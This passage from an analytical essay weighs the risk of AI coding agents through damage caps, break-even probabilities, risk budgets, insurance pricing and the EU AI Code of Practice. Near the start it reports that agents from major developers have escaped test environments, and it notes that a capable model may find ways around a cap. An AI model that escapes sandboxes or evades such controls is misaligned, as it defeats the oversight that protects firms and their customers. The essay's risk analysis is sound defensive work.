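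Like the review's miss rate, the share in the first column has to come from tests with the agent's own malicious code. Test environments are also caps. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all escaped them, in Anthropic's case through a configuration mistake. Ordinary companies are probably less careful than these developers. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently.

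Still, a cap is much easier to test than a failure rate. The firm can give the agent's account to a skilled attacker, human or AI, with instructions to do as much damage as possible, rather than wait for the agent to misbehave. The strongest caps rely on what is physically or legally out of the agent's reach. An agent can't leak customer records from a system that holds none, whereas a software rule against reading them may have a flaw. The firm should repeat the test when the model changes, because a more capable model may find a way around the cap that the last one missed.

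### Ruin and other people's losses

Expected loss is a reasonable guide for a firm that can absorb a breach and carry on. A firm with $3.5 million that loses $3.1 million may have to close, and then it can't make up the loss from later savings. Economists often allow for this by valuing wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of it is as bad as doubling it is good. If the firm has capital *W* and every breach costs *D*, the break-even probability becomes approximately

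*p* = (500 / *W*) / ln(*W* / (*W* − *D*))

For a firm with $31 million, this is 0.00015, almost the same as before. For the firm with $3.5 million, it is 0.00007, so that firm should turn down the full-access agent even if the rate is exactly 0.0001.

Losses that fall on others have the opposite effect and make a firm less careful than it should be. In the earlier breakdown, a breach cost the firm $1,000,000 and everyone together $1,850,000. Counting everyone's losses lowers the break-even probability from 0.0005 to 0.00027. The gap can be much wider for a small supplier with many customers. If its code does $100 million of damage but it has only $2 million to lose, its own break-even probability is 0.00025, while society's is 0.000005, fifty times lower.

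Even if the total is favorable, the firm may not be entitled to take the risk. The firm keeps the $500, while most of the damage falls on customers who may not have agreed to the risk and may never receive compensation.

### Budgets and limits

A risk budget is a simple rule that limits total expected loss and lets managers trade one risk against another. In the courier example from the Delegation Risk Framework, an organization allows $500 of expected loss a day and has used $204.75. Sending another $10,000 with a courier named Frank would add an estimated $440, so the system blocks the delivery. But Frank has had losses on two of 15 deliveries, which is compatible with a loss rate anywhere from 1.7% to 40%. If each loss took the whole amount, the expected loss on the new delivery could be anywhere from $170 to $4,000, so it is unclear whether the delivery would fit within the remaining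 $295.25.

A firm can also set a limit on the probability of a severe loss, or on the worst credible loss, which is the largest loss its assessors consider realistic. The table applies a hypothetical limit of each type to the coding agent, using the firm's distributions for probability and damage. In the table, the worst credible loss is the amount that only 1% of breaches exceed.

| Limit | Full access | $50,000 cap that always holds | $50,000 cap that fails in one breach out of ten |
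|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of $2,000 a month | $16,400 (over) | $270 (within) | $1,900 (within) |
| 1% chance a year of losing over $1 million | 3% (over) | Almost zero (within) | 0.3% (within) |
| Worst credible loss of $5 million | $33 million (over) | $50,000 (within) | $6.8 million (over) |

The unreliable cap passes the first two tests because breaches are rare, but it fails the third because that test does not depend on how rare they are. The limit on probability, like value at risk, does not account for how far a loss exceeds $1 million.

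For a failure whose rate nobody can confirm, the limit on the worst credible loss is the most useful of the three, because the firm can check what the agent has access to today. The firm must still judge which losses are credible, and an assessor who dismisses the possibility that the cap will fail would approve the agent in the last column. The limit also rules out some activities that are worth a very small chance of a very large loss. A budget works better for buggy code, which occurs often enough for the firm to count cases.

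### What a premium includes

Insurance replaces an uncertain large loss with a known yearly cost. The price is also an outside estimate of the expected loss, made by a company that loses money if the price is too low. *Fidelity Insurance*, a page of the Delegation Risk Framework about cover for employee theft, uses such prices with almost no adjustment. If Alice can pay $5,000 a year to insure $1 million that she entrusts to Bob, the page treats $5,000 as the expected loss from Bob's possible dishonesty, apart from anything the policy excludes.

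But the same page puts insurers' expenses at 20% to 30%, which leaves about $4,000 for claims. That amount doesn't give a probability either, because it could reflect a 0.4% chance of losing the full $1 million or a 3.4% chance of losing $117,000, the median loss in a survey of fraud cases that the page cites.

In *The Insurer's Dilemma*, a fictional dialogue on the same site, a client expects to lose $20,000 a year and insures 60% of it, for a base premium of $12,000. The insurer adds $3,600 for moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, and $1,000 for administration. The final premium of $16,600 is 38% above the $12,000 in claims expected if the client's behavior doesn't change, but 17% below the client's total expected loss. The premium also depends on who else buys insurance. This insurer's clients have an incident rate of 12%, compared with 5% across the industry,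 because people who expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance.

For rare, severe failures, the charge for bad years can be larger than the expected claims. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a pricing formula for AI agents:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claims + λ × expected shortfall

Here θ is the fraction added to expected claims, and λ sets the charge for the worst 5% of outcomes. At a known rate of 0.0001 and a damage of $1,000,000, the coding agent has expected claims of $24,000 a year and an expected shortfall of $480,000. With hypothetical values of 0.3 for θ and 0.1 for λ, the premium is $79,200. Dividing the premium by $1,000,000 would give a 7.9% chance of a breach each year, more than three times the true 2.4%.

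Xu and colleagues would use an agent only if its benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The coding agent saves $120,000 a year, which leaves about $40,000 after the premium to cover controls and the remaining risk. They also argue that an agent is insurable only in a defined role with bounded permissions, because otherwise its past runs are a poor guide to its future ones.

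Evidence for the method is limited because no real claims histories exist for AI agents. In a simulated portfolio, basing prices on the customer, the task and the agent's actions cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the "true" losses came from rules the researchers wrote. On 5,000 real coding runs, their risk score was only modestly better than chance at separating bad runs from good ones, scoring 0.64 where guessing would score 0.5.

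### How insurers treat agents

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing policies that do not mention AI or charge for it. A firm that treated its unchanged cyber premium as an outside estimate of its agent's risk would conclude that the agent adds none. A policy that does not mention AI may not cover the agent, either. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that such policies could lead to disputed claims.

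Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI explicitly. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI in US general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel). The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third only for injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers are filing with state regulators to use these exclusions, probably as a first step toward adopting them.

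Cyber policies, which matter more for the coding agent, have changed less. Claims Journal reports that insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. Some executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision is not a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. Even without an exclusion, losses caused by the coding agent could go uncovered, because most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access, and the firm gave this agent its access deliberately.

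This difference between types of policy may explain why accounts of the market conflict. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Kenneally founded a company that aims to help underwriters price AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Insurers' approaches also differ by country. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

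Insurers sell dedicated AI cover, but much of it is for other risks. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover problems such as underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September. Harbor, a startup, is closer to what the coding agent needs. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. If Harbor had only that money to pay claims, four breaches at $3.1 million each would exhaust it.

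Policy limits also leave the firm exposed to much of the loss from the most severe failures. Under the damage distribution used above, a $5 million limit would cover 86% of breaches in full, but 44% of the average loss would fall on the firm or its victims. Cover may be hardest to find for failures that hit many firms at once. Trout and colleagues note that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and advise insurers to exclude losses from those providers' failures for now. They think cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, though the lead author works for an AI insurance company.

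Claims data will always lag behind agents that change this fast, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in pricing. That is sensible, but it would make the premium less useful as a second opinion, since the insurer and the developer might rely on the same tests. An insurer's refusal to provide coverage is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect fear of correlated losses rather than a high probability of severe failure at this firm.

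The firm could learn more by asking for two quotes, one with full access and one with restricted access. Many of the additions would be similar in both, so the difference would show roughly how much the insurer thinks the restrictions are worth.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The code does not require numbers, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this step "quantifies" probability and severity. Estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a developer can give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or rate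 a risk as "moderate".

The decision to release a model doesn't have to depend on the estimate. Developers define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks when it has a 50% chance of solving challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then add safeguards, such as identity checks and monitoring, but doesn't have to state the probability of an attack. METR offers this framework as an example, not necessarily as its ideal.

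Like damage caps, capability tiers have the advantage that a developer can measure them now. But somebody still has to judge how dangerous a model in a given tier is, and two equally capable models may differ greatly in how often they misbehave. The code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been.

The reporting rules may be more useful than the estimate. Developers must give the EU's AI Office their estimates, their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The rules do not apply to the firm with the coding agent, because the chapter covers developers of models, not companies that use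 them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

### What to ask for

The firm's managers can still ask for something similar. If an assessor tells them that malicious code costs "$100 per deployment", they should see at least these answers beside the figure:

| Question | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| What counts as the event, and per what? | Malicious code reaching production, per deployment, with 240 deployments a year |
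| What evidence supports the probability? | None, since 0.0001 is an assumption |
| How wide is the range, and what is the mean? | 0.00001 to 0.001, with a mean expected loss of $821 per deployment |
| Who bears the loss, and could they survive it? | The firm up to its capital and insurance, then its customers |
| How bad could it get, and what limits it? | $33 million or more with full access, or $50,000 with restricted access if the cap holds |
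| At what probability would the decision change? | 0.00016 with full access, 1% with restricted access |
| When does the estimate expire? | When the model, its permissions or its safeguards change |

The second answer is poor, and the firm may not be able to improve it before it has to decide. The fifth and sixth answers are enough to favor restricted access, provided someone has tried to break the cap.
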